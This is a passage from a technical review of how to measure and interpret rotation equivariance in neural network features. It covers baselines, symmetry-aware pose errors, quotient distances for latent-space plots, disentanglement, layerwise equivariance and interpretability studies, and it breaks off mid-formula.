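Matching each point to its nearest neighbour avoids the need for a list of the object's symmetries, but Hodaň and colleagues warn that it can give low errors even for distinguishable poses. Brégier and colleagues give the example of a can, which gets nearly the same score upright and upside down.

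An object's pose can also be ambiguous in only some images, such as those where a mug's handle is out of sight. One of the contest's scores handles this by comparing only the visible surfaces. *Corr2Distrib* (2025) uses the BOP-Distrib benchmark, which instead gives the full range of correct poses for each image.

Some large errors remain after allowing for symmetry, and these come from the network. Xiang and Li tested single networks on a point cloud with four symmetries. The average errors were between 4.5° and 6.5°, but the largest were about 116°, close to the maximum of 120° that these symmetries allow. When the system could select from the outputs of four functions, the largest error fell to between 3° and 5°.

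### What a useless result would score

Even in a carefully prepared test, a score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline shuffles the pairs of features, comparing each original object with a rotated version of a different one. This preserves the number of inputs and the spread of the features, and removes only the relationship that the test is supposed to detect.

Schlesinger and colleagues' results show why this is necessary. The table again covers the Laplacian features combined with squared values, which are exactly equivariant to quarter turns but follow no linear rule.

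| Score | Perfect | These features | Shuffled pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error, assuming no change | 0 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| Error of the best linear map | 0 | About 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Error of the best rotation | 0 | About 0.7 | 1.47 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.74 | 0.003 |

Although two of the errors are both about 0.7, the first is 30% below chance and the second is about 50% below. The error of 1.36 is barely better than chance, so that test detects almost nothing. The CKA of 0.74 is far above chance, but it would be no evidence if shuffled pairs also scored 0.74. Dividing the invariance error by M, the average distance between different objects, already makes a similar comparison.

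A second baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is evidence of learning, because even random weights may give a picture and its rotated copy similar features. The two images have the same overall brightness and many of the same shapes. Kvinge and colleagues note that rotation changes images with fine detail more than smooth ones, and doesn't change a uniform image at all.

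The untrained network can also score better than the trained one, as it did in the earlier examples of near-collapse. This usually means the metric gives better scores to networks that hardly respond to their input, and the tester should choose another metric or scale this one differently.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A network may be invariant on images like those it was trained on but not on others. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary networks on rotated digits, then tested them on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, other handwritten characters and greyscale photographs. Some of the learned invariance carried over, since the networks' features were much more invariant than those of untrained networks and, by Euclidean distance, only slightly less invariant than those of networks with built-in equivariance. But judged by output probabilities, the trained ordinary networks were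 the least invariant of the three, behind even the nearly collapsed untrained networks.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* found a sharper decline. It trained small, fully connected networks on digits in four orientations and tested them on images that changed gradually from digits to clothing. All the rotations were quarter turns, so interpolation can't explain the results. On the digits, a network trained with augmentation was 94.0% accurate, nearly matching the 94.6% of a network with built-in invariance. Mixing even a little clothing into the images made the augmentation-trained network's output probabilities differ much more between orientations. A third network, trained with a penalty on its invariance error, remained nearly invariant but was only 87.9% accurate on the digits.

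Before the images changed, the augmented network's predictions were fairly stable across orientations, but the raw scores behind them were not, which was a warning sign. The scores' invariance error was 98.6, compared with 0.02 for the network trained with the penalty. These errors aren't normalized, so part of the gap may be because the penalized network is less sensitive to all changes.

The two studies are compatible, since both found that output probabilities were a weak point. A network often gives its top classes similar probabilities when an image is unfamiliar, so a small change in its features can change the predicted class. Kvinge and colleagues also used convolutional networks and recalculated M for each new set of images.

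Training with augmentation can produce invariance as strong as building it in. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that both approaches have the same best solutions for linear networks trained to minimise squared error. According to the paper, this is generally not true of more complicated networks or other losses, but its experiments suggest that nonlinear networks can learn invariance from enough data. The networks that lost their invariance on clothing had only 10,000 training images, which may be part of the reason.

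### A protocol for a sound measurement

1. Specify the transformations, range of angles and types of object that the claim covers. Leave out classes whose correct label changes under rotation.
2. Rotate point clouds directly and render 3D models again in each new pose. For rotated photographs, apply the same circular mask to every version.
3. Test quarter turns first, then random angles. In three dimensions, draw the rotations as normalised quaternions. Report the worst error as well as the average.
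4. For images, measure the resampling floor with the same metric. If the network's error is close to it, repeat the test on a finer grid.
5. List each object's symmetries. Take the smallest pose error over them, and leave these turns out of feature comparisons.
6. Report the scores for shuffled pairs and for an untrained network next to the model's own.
7. Repeat the test on new objects and on images unlike the training data, and recalculate the baselines each time.

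## What distances and plots of the latent space show

People who explore a latent space usually assume that nearby points represent similar objects, that moving in a given direction changes one property, and that a two-dimensional plot shows the space accurately. A good equivariance score doesn't justify these assumptions, and the first can fail because the encoder is equivariant.

### One object, many vectors

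An equivariant encoder that keeps track of pose gives each object an orbit of vectors, one for each pose. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) point out in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* that the dataset contains only the vectors for the poses each object happened to be in. The distance between two objects' vectors therefore depends on those poses.

Their remedy is the quotient distance, which compares the two orbits at their closest:

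d(z₁, z₂) = min over g of ‖z₁ − g·z₂‖,

where g·z₂ is the latent action ρ(g) applied to z₂. For the weighted sum m, the best turn makes the two features point the same way, so the quotient distance is the difference between their lengths. The table uses the small triangle and the copy twice its size from the earlier sections.

| Pair | Plain distance | Quotient distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small at 0°, small at 180° | 2.34 | 0 |
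| Large at 0°, large at 90° | 6.63 | 0 |
| Small at 0°, large at 0° | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Small at 0°, large at 180° | 5.86 | 3.51 |

In any given pose, the large triangle is closer by plain distance to the small triangle in the same pose than to itself after a quarter turn. A clustering algorithm that relies on this distance could easily group these features by pose instead of by object.

The quotient distance removes the effect of pose only if the latent action preserves lengths. Suppose an encoder stores the horizontal part of m at ten times its normal size. The smallest distance from the small triangle to the large triangle's orbit is then 4.54 when the small triangle is at 0° and 3.51 when it is at 90°. Schmidt and colleagues guarantee recovery of the features only up to an unknown matrix, which allows this kind of stretching.

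### Plots, interpolation and nearest neighbours

Hansen and colleagues tested the argument on a steerable network trained to classify rotated handwritten digits. They plotted the first two principal components of its equivariant features, and the ten digits appeared thoroughly mixed. They then passed the same features through a random linear map whose output doesn't change when the digit rotates. In the new plot the digits formed clear groups, and a nearest-neighbour classifier also did better, so the network had already separated the digits before the map was applied.

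The second experiment used permutations instead of rotations. The atoms of a molecule have no natural order, so listing them differently describes the same molecule. The model, a permutation-equivariant variational autoencoder (VAE), was trained on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. A VAE is a type of autoencoder that encourages a smooth latent space. The encoder outputs one number per atom, and reordering the atoms reorders the numbers.

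Here, sorting the numbers in each code is an exact remedy. For example, the codes (1, 5) and (4, 2) are 4.24 apart, but their sorted versions, (1, 5) and (2, 4), are 1.41 apart, which is the quotient distance. Sorting always gives the quotient distance because putting two out-of-order numbers in order can't increase a code's distance from a sorted code.

The sorted codes did better in three tests:

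- **Plots.** With the atoms in random order, the first two principal components showed no relationship to the molecules' properties. After sorting, clear patterns appeared.
- **Interpolation.** The team decoded points along straight lines between pairs of molecules. Over 10,000 such lines, successive molecules differed less when the endpoints were sorted. Without sorting, even a line between two codes for one molecule can go wrong. The codes (1, 5) and (5, 1) describe the same molecule, but the point halfway between them is (3, 3), which may decode to a different one. Every point on a line between two sorted codes is itself sorted.
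- **Prediction.** They predicted each molecule's properties from those of its nearest neighbours. The errors were consistently lowest with sorted codes, which also beat several common ways of pooling the numbers.

### Networks without built-in equivariance

The problem can also occur without an equivariant architecture. Hansen and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network on randomly rotated digits and plotted features from an intermediate layer using t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together in two dimensions. The digits separated well when the test images were upright but not when they were randomly rotated. This is a visual comparison of one small network, but it agrees with Bruintjes and colleagues' finding that intermediate layers are more equivariant than invariant. A plot of upright photographs can therefore look well organised just because the photographs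 share an orientation.

Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2024), in *Orientation-invariant autoencoders learn robust representations for shape profiling of cells and organelles*, measured the effect on an ordinary VAE. When they trained it on two classes of ellipses, the classes formed two nested circles in the latent space, and an ellipse's position around its circle encoded its orientation. m gives the same picture for two triangles. Although the arrangement is regular, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, failed to separate the classes because ellipses on opposite sides of one circle are further apart than neighbours on different circles.

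They then made a rotated copy of each synthetic cell image and sorted the images' features into ten clusters. The VAE put the image and its copy in different clusters 58% of the time, compared with 7.4% for a VAE with an invariant encoder. Random assignment to ten equal clusters would separate 90% of pairs. The errors were less common for rotations near 0° and 180°, as expected if orientation caused them, because an elongated cell looks similar after half a turn.

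Biologists often try to prevent this by aligning the images before training. Burgess and colleagues tested this approach on real human cells. They found pairs of cells with nearly the same shape and checked whether each was among the other's 100 nearest neighbours. Alignment followed by an ordinary VAE failed this check more often than the invariant encoder on both datasets (533 and 1,718 pairs). It also put more of the pairs in different clusters, although on the smaller dataset the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In some of the failed pairs, alignment had turned the two cells in different directions. Any canonicaliser that handles all possible shapes must do this to some nearly identical shapes (see the section on canonical poses).

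### What an invariant projection loses

An invariant projection maps the features to a space where pose has no effect. It can also erase differences between objects.

The random linear maps that worked for digits would erase m. If a linear map L gives the same output for every rotation of m, that output must equal L applied to the average of m over a full rotation, which is 0. More generally, the output of an invariant linear map depends only on the average of its input over the orbit. The digit network had some channels of an invariant type, which averaging leaves unchanged, so the projection could keep their information. Hansen and colleagues add that these maps generally can't be inverted, so they don't allow interpolation.

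Taking the length of m avoids this loss, because it distinguishes the triangles and gives the exact quotient distance. But if an encoder outputs several vectors, their lengths omit the angles between them. Suppose one planar vector of length 1 points to a teapot's spout and another to its handle. The handle is opposite the spout on an ordinary teapot and at a right angle to it on a side-handled one. All the lengths are 1, so they can't distinguish the teapots, although the quotient distance between them is 1.08.

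In *Interpretable representation learning for 3D multi-piece intracellular structures using point clouds*, Vasan, Ferrante and colleagues (2025) use an encoder that turns structures inside cells into vectors that rotate with the structure, and they take the vectors' lengths as invariant features. For structures made of separate dots, the decoder has to reconstruct the dots from these lengths and a rotation, which encourages the encoder to store the shape in the lengths. For more complex structures, they compute the lengths only after training, so the encoder could store part of the shape in the angles.

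If pose matters, removing it discards useful information. Vasan and colleagues tested their models on synthetic cells whose dots followed one of six rules, three of which differed in the angle of a plane. The invariant models were slightly worse than the ordinary ones at identifying the rule, as the team expected.

*Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically whether a better projection could keep all the distances. The distortion of a map is the largest factor by which it stretches a distance divided by the smallest, so a distortion of 1 means that all distances keep their proportions. The table gives the lowest possible distortion for any map from orbits to ordinary vectors.

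| Features and latent action | Lowest possible distortion |
| --- | --- |
| A list of numbers, reordered | 1 (by sorting) |
| One planar vector, rotated | 1 (by taking its length) |
| Two or more planar vectors, rotated together | √2, or 1.41 |
| Three or more 3D vectors, rotated together | Between 1.41 and 2.83 |

A distortion of 1.41 means that the nearest neighbour found after the projection is at most 1.41 times as far away, in quotient distance, as the true one. For the teapots, a map that reaches this limit multiplies every pair of features, including each with itself, and divides by the overall length. It conjugates one feature in each product (reverses its angle), which cancels a shared rotation but keeps the angle between the vectors. The map places the two teapots 1.41 apart instead of 1.08.

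Exact sorting works for Hansen and colleagues' molecules only because the encoder outputs a single number per atom. With two numbers per atom, sorting each column separately loses track of which numbers belong together, so it would make the sets {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)} identical. Sorting along many directions can distinguish them, but *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) cites a proof that the distortion of such methods grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points.

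### Do directions have meaning?

Adding a fixed vector to the features is a common way to explore a latent space, but no fixed vector can represent a turn. If adding v turned an object by 90°, adding it four times would bring the object back to its starting pose, so 4v, and therefore v, would be 0. With m, for example, a quarter turn from 0° moves the triangle's features up and to the left, while the next one moves them down and to the left. In three dimensions, addition also fails because the order of rotations matters but the order of additions doesn't. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) states more generally that no flat vector space lets addition stand for the composition of 3D rotations.

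In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) replace single directions with subspaces. Their definition applies when the group of transformations is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ, so each factor can act independently of the others. A representation is disentangled with respect to this product if it is equivariant and its latent space splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ. It is linearly disentangled if each factor also acts by matrices.

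Their example is an object on a grid with N positions in each direction and N colours arranged in a circle. An object that leaves one edge of the grid returns at the opposite edge. The encoder

f(x, y, c) = (e^{2πix/N}, e^{2πiy/N}, e^{2πic/N})

is linearly disentangled, because a step to the right multiplies the first number by e^{2πi/N} and leaves the others alone. Each part is a plane, so one property takes two coordinates. Higgins and colleagues also trained an existing type of VAE on pictures of this world. It represented each property by an approximately straight line, which gives the property a direction but loses the fact that the two edges meet.

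The definition depends on how one divides the transformations, and it rules out some divisions that seem natural. For example, rotations about the x, y and z axes can't have separate subspaces, because they don't commute. Rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour. It can also be separate from position if the object turns about its own centre, because turning and shifting are then independent. If the object turns about a fixed point in the room, the turn also moves it, so rotation and position are entangled.

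Higgins and colleagues don't offer a method for learning such a representation. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) argues that still images aren't enough, and that the learner also needs to observe how actions change them.

One way to score the result is to undo each known transformation in the latent space and measure how far apart the features remain. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) uses a score of this kind from *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020). For m, dividing by e^{iθ} returns every pose of the small triangle to 1.17, so the spread is 0. Like many of the earlier scores, this one can be perfect for a constant encoder.

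### Separating class from pose

Marchetti and colleagues designed an encoder that outputs separate codes for class and pose. The pose code h is a member of the group itself. If the object turns by g, the class code should stay the same and h should become gh. SIE similarly splits its representation into two halves, but its pose half is an ordinary vector.

They prove that this representation loses no information if four conditions hold:

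1. Every transformation except the identity changes every input.
2. Different objects have different class codes.
3. The group is known, and so is the transformation between the two inputs in each training pair.
4. The equivariance error is exactly zero for all pairs.

A trained network meets the last condition only approximately. In one experiment, Marchetti and colleagues applied 20 rotations in a row to the features of chair pictures. The nearest of 32 candidates was the correct view 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a method that learns its latent action and 87% for one that represents the pose by a single 3D vector. The dataset contained only three chairs, so this result provides little evidence about new objects.

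Even with all four conditions, distances between pose codes are guaranteed to be correct only within one object. When Marchetti and colleagues trained the encoder on views from a robot moving through two apartments, the position codes reproduced a map of each apartment. But each object can have its own reference pose. One chair's code for "facing forwards" may be another chair's code for "facing left", so a plot that combines several objects' pose codes can put chairs that face different ways at the same point.

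Distances between class codes do not necessarily show how similar objects are. The proof requires only that different objects have different codes, and the training loss pushes these codes apart without using labels for which objects are alike. A mug could end up closer to a chair than to another mug. Marchetti and colleagues also note that any change missing from the list of transformations creates a new class. If the list omits changes in texture, a striped chair and a plain one of the same shape count as different objects.

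Symmetric objects violate the first condition. Pérez Rey and colleagues tested five objects turned about one axis, three of which look the same after a quarter turn. With a single pose code per image, the nearest of 20 candidates was correct 54% of the time. When they let the encoder output a set of possible poses, accuracy rose to about 91%. The set has to be at least as large as the number of symmetries, so the method can't exactly represent a cylinder, which has infinitely many.

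### A reference frame that the network chooses

In *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) train an ordinary image network to produce features with a known latent action. They call these features a symmetric embedding. In one experiment, the network mapped each picture of a teapot to a rotation matrix. It was trained so that multiplying this matrix by a known rotation would give the matrix for the next picture.

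The training never specifies which matrix belongs to an upright teapot. The network settled on a frame that points downwards, so its output for a teapot in orientation g is gh, where h is an unknown but fixed rotation. The rotation between two pictures is still correct, because h cancels:

(g₂h)(g₁h)⁻¹ = g₂g₁⁻¹.

One picture with a known orientation is enough to find h. Without h, the matrices show how the teapot has turned but not which way it faces.

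Park and colleagues compared this network with two others. One has no enforced symmetry, and the other is an earlier autoencoder whose latent space also consists of rotations but which is trained without known rotations. To measure "traversal hits", they turned the teapot in 12° steps about each axis and checked whether the model could distinguish the 30 positions.

| Measure | Symmetric embedding | No enforced symmetry | Earlier autoencoder |
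| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traversal hits, yaw | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Traversal hits, pitch | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Traversal hits, roll | 100% | 87% | 3% |
| Correct next view among similar ones | 100% | 94% | 1% |
| Equivariance error | 0.05 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| Distance invariance error (× 100) | 0.45 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The network without enforced symmetry predicted the next view well but almost ignored yaw, so a model can score well on prediction without representing the full pose. If the equivariance error is the Frobenius distance between rotation matrices, an error of 0.05 corresponds to about 2°. Two random rotation matrices are 2.40 apart on average by this measure, so the other two models did no better than chance.

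The distance invariance error in the last row is the average change in the distance between two inputs' features when both inputs undergo the same transformation. It can be computed without knowing the latent action, but it can be misleading. The earlier autoencoder barely distinguishes the teapot's orientations, so its distances are always small and can't change much, and it scores nearly as well as the symmetric embedding. Even when the error is 0, plain distances can still depend on pose. Turning both triangles by 90° leaves their features 3.51 apart, but turning only one changes the distance.

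### Better equivariance, worse plots

Features that follow pose more faithfully can produce a less readable plot. Suppose an encoder outputs a number s, which is −1 for mugs and 1 for bowls, and a pose code 2e^{iα}, where α is the direction the object faces. Over many objects in random poses, s has a variance of 1, and each of the two pose coordinates has a variance of 2. The first two principal components therefore contain only pose, and plotting them gives a single ring on which mugs and bowls are completely mixed, even though s separates them perfectly.

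If a little random noise replaces the pose code, the new encoder's output doesn't change predictably when an object turns, and nobody can recover the pose from it, but its plot shows two neat clusters. Someone who needed pose information and judged the encoders by their plots would choose the wrong one.

Konstantinou and colleagues expect the nearest neighbours from an invariant encoder to be objects of the same class in varied poses, and those from an equivariant encoder to be objects in the query's pose. In their examples from 3DIEBench-T, EquiCaps and AugSelf consistently retrieved similar poses, and CapsIE did so less accurately. The other methods, including some trained for equivariance, did not. AugSelf never learns a latent action, so neighbours with matching poses show that pose strongly affects distances in the latent space, but they don't show that the features change with pose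 according to a rule.

Colouring the points by pose as well as class would show the order in the ring of mugs and bowls. A plot of an invariant projection, which here would recover s, is better for comparing objects. To see how the features represent pose, it is better to plot one object at a time, because different objects may have different reference frames.

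## Whether a measured symmetry explains how the model works

A person can explore a latent space without knowing what the network does with it. Explaining how the network works also requires knowing what it computes and which internal parts carry the information. Getting from a good equivariance score to such an explanation takes four claims:

1. The features follow a regular latent action on the test data.
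2. This action identifies a pose code, the part of the features that records pose.
3. The network uses this code to produce its output.
4. A person can read the code.

A good score directly supports only the claim of a regular latent action, and the other three claims can be false even when the score is perfect.

The score may also describe an average of networks rather than any single one. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, prove that augmentation can make the average output of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, equivariant even if its members are not. If one network outputs 1 for a triangle pointing right and 0 for one pointing left, and another does the reverse, their average is invariant, at 0.5 for both triangles, although neither network is invariant on its own.

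### Two encoders with perfect scores

Suppose an encoder outputs an object's size, which is 3, followed by a two-number pose code that turns with the object. An engineer multiplies this three-number vector by the orthogonal matrix Q, whose rows are (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

| Pose | Original features | After multiplying by Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | (3, 3, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
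| 90° | (3, 0, 3) | (4, 1, 1) |
| 180° | (3, −3, 0) | (3, 0, −3) |
| 270° | (3, 0, −3) | (0, 3, −3) |

The latent action changes from ρ(g) to Qρ(g)Qᵀ. Under the new action, the equivariance error is

‖Qf(gx) − Qρ(g)Qᵀ·Qf(x)‖ = ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖,

the same as before. CKA doesn't change either, because Q preserves all dot products. But each number now mixes size with pose, so no single coordinate has a clear meaning. A random orthogonal matrix would do the same to features with thousands of dimensions. Bökman (2024), in *Equivariant deep learning with applications in computer vision*, notes that the individual dimensions of a network's intermediate features generally have no concrete interpretation.

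The latent action still makes it possible to find the pose code. The average of the scrambled features over the four poses is (2, 2, −1), which points in the direction that pose doesn't affect. The component of the features along this direction is 3, the size, in every pose, and the plane perpendicular to it contains the pose code. But the action can't separate properties that don't change with pose. If the encoder stored size, colour and texture, any mixture of the three would also stay the same in every pose.

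Trained networks may not scramble their features this thoroughly. ReLU acts on each number separately, and the only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after it are those that reorder the numbers and multiply them by positive factors, which gives individual neurons a special status. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) cites an earlier finding that rotating the space spanned by a network's neurons makes them less interpretable.

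The other encoder brings each object to a canonical pose, then applies a hash function, which turns the data into a number that looks random. A mug might get 17, a nearly identical mug 88 and a chair 18. The codes are perfectly invariant to pose, even for new objects, and they differ between objects, so the normalised invariance error is 0. But the distances between codes don't reflect how similar the objects are. In this example, the first mug's nearest neighbour is the chair. Category retrieval would reveal this by scoring at chance.

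### Does an equivariant network need equivariant layers?

A network could be equivariant as a whole because each layer is, or because later layers correct for earlier ones that are not. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network can be invariant even if its parts are not. In their example, the network averages two numbers, so swapping them does not change the output. Its first part maps (x, y) to (2x, y), and its second maps (u, v) to (u + 2v)/4. The first part turns (1, 3) into (2, 3), but it turns the swapped input (3, 1) into (6, 1) rather than (3, 2).

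This example depends on the assumption that the latent action swaps the two features. The first part instead follows the rule (u, v) → (2v, u/2), which takes (2, 3) to (6, 1), and the second part is invariant under this rule. Both parts are therefore equivariant if the tester uses this rule instead of the swap.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that this holds for a large class of networks. Their main condition is identifiability, which means that two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by a rearrangement of the hidden layers, such as renumbering the neurons. In outline, the argument is:

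1. Change the first layer's weights so that it rotates the input, and the last layer's so that it undoes the rotation's effect on the output.
2. Because the network is equivariant, these changes cancel, and the new weights compute the same function as the old ones.
3. By identifiability, the new weights differ from the old ones only by a rearrangement of each hidden layer.
4. These rearrangements are the layers' latent actions.

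The latent action must be one of the layer's own rearrangements, so it can't be an arbitrary lookup table. In tanh networks, it can only reorder neurons and flip their signs.

If the theorem applies to a tanh network that is exactly equivariant to every planar rotation, the network's active hidden features must be invariant to rotation. A tanh layer has a finite number of rearrangements, N, and repeating any of them N times restores the original arrangement. A rotation by θ consists of N rotations by θ/N, so its latent action repeats one rearrangement N times and leaves the layer unchanged. A tanh network covered by the theorem can encode pose exactly for a finite set of rotations, such as quarter turns, but only approximately for all angles.

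The theorem has important limits. Identifiability is an open problem for deep ReLU networks, and the theorem doesn't cover skip connections, which most modern networks have. It also assumes exact equivariance and may require replacing the weights with equivalent ones that switch off any neurons with no effect on the output.

Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that encouraged equivariance to mirroring. They fitted a linear map from the features of random noise images to the features of their mirror images, then measured the map's error on other noise images. In networks trained to reproduce their input, the median error after the first layer was 0.03 with tanh but 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the next linear layer, the error with GELU fell to 0.11.

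Because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, two neurons with opposite filters can carry a signal past the nonlinearity. The equivariance appears only when the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, so a test of the first layer alone would miss much of it.

### Why two studies of trained networks disagree

Kvinge and colleagues found that augmentation doesn't make a network's layers equivariant. They trained ordinary convolutional networks on rotated digits and used a version of G-EED to measure whether each channel's map rotated with the image. After a small jump at the start of training, this measure barely changed in any layer. The final features and output probabilities did become more invariant, so Kvinge and colleagues concluded that the last layers produce the invariance.

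In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl reached a more positive conclusion about mirror images. They flipped every filter in a trained network horizontally, reordered the channels to match the original network, and averaged the two networks' weights. If every filter is symmetric or has a mirror image among the other filters, the reordered copy matches the original and averaging changes nothing. The more accuracy the merged network loses, the further the original is from having equivariant layers.

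The table shows their results for VGG11, an 11-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The invariance penalty increases with the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image.

| Training | Invariance error | Share of accuracy lost by merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flipped images | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Flipped images | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Flipped images, penalty added later | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| Flipped images, penalty throughout | 0.06 | 0.2% |
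| Built-in mirror symmetry | 0.00 | 0.1% |

More invariant networks lost less accuracy, so their layers were closer to equivariant. Four differences between the studies help explain the disagreement:

- **The latent action.** Kvinge and colleagues' main test required each channel to turn in place, whereas Bökman and Kahl allowed channels to trade places. A network with mirrored twin filters would fail the first kind of test and pass the second.
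- **The transformation.** A flip needs at most two versions of a filter and only rearranges pixels. Turns of 45° need up to eight versions and involve interpolation.
- **The training.** Bökman and Kahl's strongest results came from the invariance penalty. Augmentation alone, the method that Kvinge and colleagues studied, reduced the loss only from 5.0% to 4.0%.
- **The data.** Many objects in photographs look natural when mirrored, which may explain why even the network trained without flipped images lost only 5.0%.

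The choice of latent action can't be the whole explanation. Kvinge and colleagues also searched for rotated copies of filters in AlexNet by comparing randomly chosen filter channels with the channels of other filters at every quarter turn. They found exact copies in a network with built-in symmetry but not in ordinary networks, and training with augmentation brought ordinary networks no closer to having them. They call these experiments preliminary.

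Bökman and Kahl also found exceptions among larger networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained with labels had an invariance error of 0.23 and lost 3.8% of its accuracy when merged. A network trained without labels using DINO, a method that encourages similar features for altered copies of an image, was more invariant, with an error of 0.17, but lost 16.6%. The software that matches channels sometimes makes mistakes, which could explain part of the loss. Otherwise, the DINO network's invariance must come from something other than mirrored filters.

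Bökman and Kahl describe how a network could detect an important feature in only one orientation and still be invariant on a set of images, if the feature appears in several orientations in every image.

### Rotated copies of features

Studying individual neurons can reveal a mechanism that a score for a whole layer doesn't. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier without built-in rotation symmetry. They found groups of neurons that detect the same pattern, each in a different orientation, including a group of ten for curves. As a curve turns, the response passes from one neuron to the next, so the latent action reorders the neurons. A researcher can check this by rotating an image that activates one neuron and seeing whether the expected neighbour responds.

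The connections between neurons follow the same pattern. If T turns each feature into its rotated version, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the weight of the connection from feature a to feature b. For example, each curve detector in one layer excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation. Other connections turn equivariant features into invariant ones. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads both feed a detector that responds to a dog's head facing either way. This comes much closer to an explanation than a score does, because it identifies both the parts that carry orientation and the step that removes it.

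Some sets are missing members, and Olah and colleagues chose several of their examples because the weights were unusually clear. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs are common in the middle ones. This fits Bökman and Kahl's positive results for mirroring and may help explain the weaker results for rotation.

Single neurons are also an unreliable guide because networks often store features in combinations of neurons. Researchers extract these combinations with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a related model that uses InceptionV1's activations for an image to predict those for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. Each dictionary item has one block of numbers per version, and comparing the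 blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. Curve features repeated only after a full turn, while a line feature repeated after half a turn.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate dictionary entry for each orientation of the same feature. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) describes an autoencoder trained to avoid this by producing the same code for every orientation of an image. A separate matrix predicts how the activations change with each rotation. The table shows how well this matrix predicted the activations after quarter turns, compared with assuming that they don't change. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the squared change that the matrix explains.

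| Network | R², fitted matrix | R², assuming no change | Share of change explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ZooBot (galaxy images) | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom (blood cell images) | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

Erdogan and Lucic regard these results as support for a linear latent action, and their interpretation is convincing for the two small networks. The R² of 0.981 for the vision transformer is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from activations that hardly change. The matrix leaves 38% of the squared change unexplained, and more for the last two networks.

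Probes trained on the equivariant autoencoders' codes identified shapes, galaxy types and cell types more accurately than probes trained on other sparse autoencoders' codes, even though the equivariant autoencoders' reconstructions were often worse. In an artificial test with known features, the equivariant autoencoders also recovered those features better when there were many of them. An autoencoder with a low reconstruction error may therefore have learned the wrong features. But a probe can succeed using features that the original network doesn't use.

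### Does the network use the pose code?

Suppose an encoder outputs two copies of m, and the next layer uses only the second. The first copy has an equivariance error of 0, and a probe can recover the pose from it perfectly, but it has no effect on the model's output.

An intervention can detect this. Let h be the rest of the network, which turns the features into an output such as the direction an object faces. The test has four steps:

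1. Run the network on x and save the features f(x).
2. Apply ρ(g) to the suspected pose code and leave the other features unchanged.
3. Run h on the altered features and compare the output with h(f(gx)), the output for an object that has really turned.
4. For comparison, make a random change of the same size to the features, then replace all the features with f(gx).

If the network relies on the code, the altered output should move most of the way to h(f(gx)), while the random change should have little effect. Outputs that don't depend on pose, such as the object's class, should stay the same.

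Applying ρ(g) to all the features is a much weaker test. If ρ(g) is accurate, the altered features are almost equal to f(gx), so h has to respond as if the object had turned. This confirms that the latent action is accurate enough for the later layers, as Lenc and Vedaldi did by passing mapped features through the rest of a classifier, but it doesn't show which features encode the pose. Altering only some of the features can mislead in a different way, because if h reads both copies of m and only one changes, the copies disagree, which never happens with a real input.

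Image-matching software, for example, finds the same physical points in two photographs by comparing numerical descriptions of those points. Bökman's "steerers" change these descriptions as if the photograph had been rotated, without running the network again. The matching step only compares descriptions, so it is clear how they are used.

In larger models, the result can be very different. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studied three models that control a simulated robot as it follows a person. A sudden push rotates the robot, so its camera loses sight of the person. The direction of rotation could be read from inside all three models, and in two of them it reached the state from which the model chooses its action.

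To find out whether the models used this information, Zlotnikov and colleagues rendered each rotation again in the opposite direction, keeping all the earlier video frames identical. They then copied parts of the internal state from the mirrored run into the original one. The share of the effect that a part carries is

M = Σ sign(D)Δ / Σ|D|,

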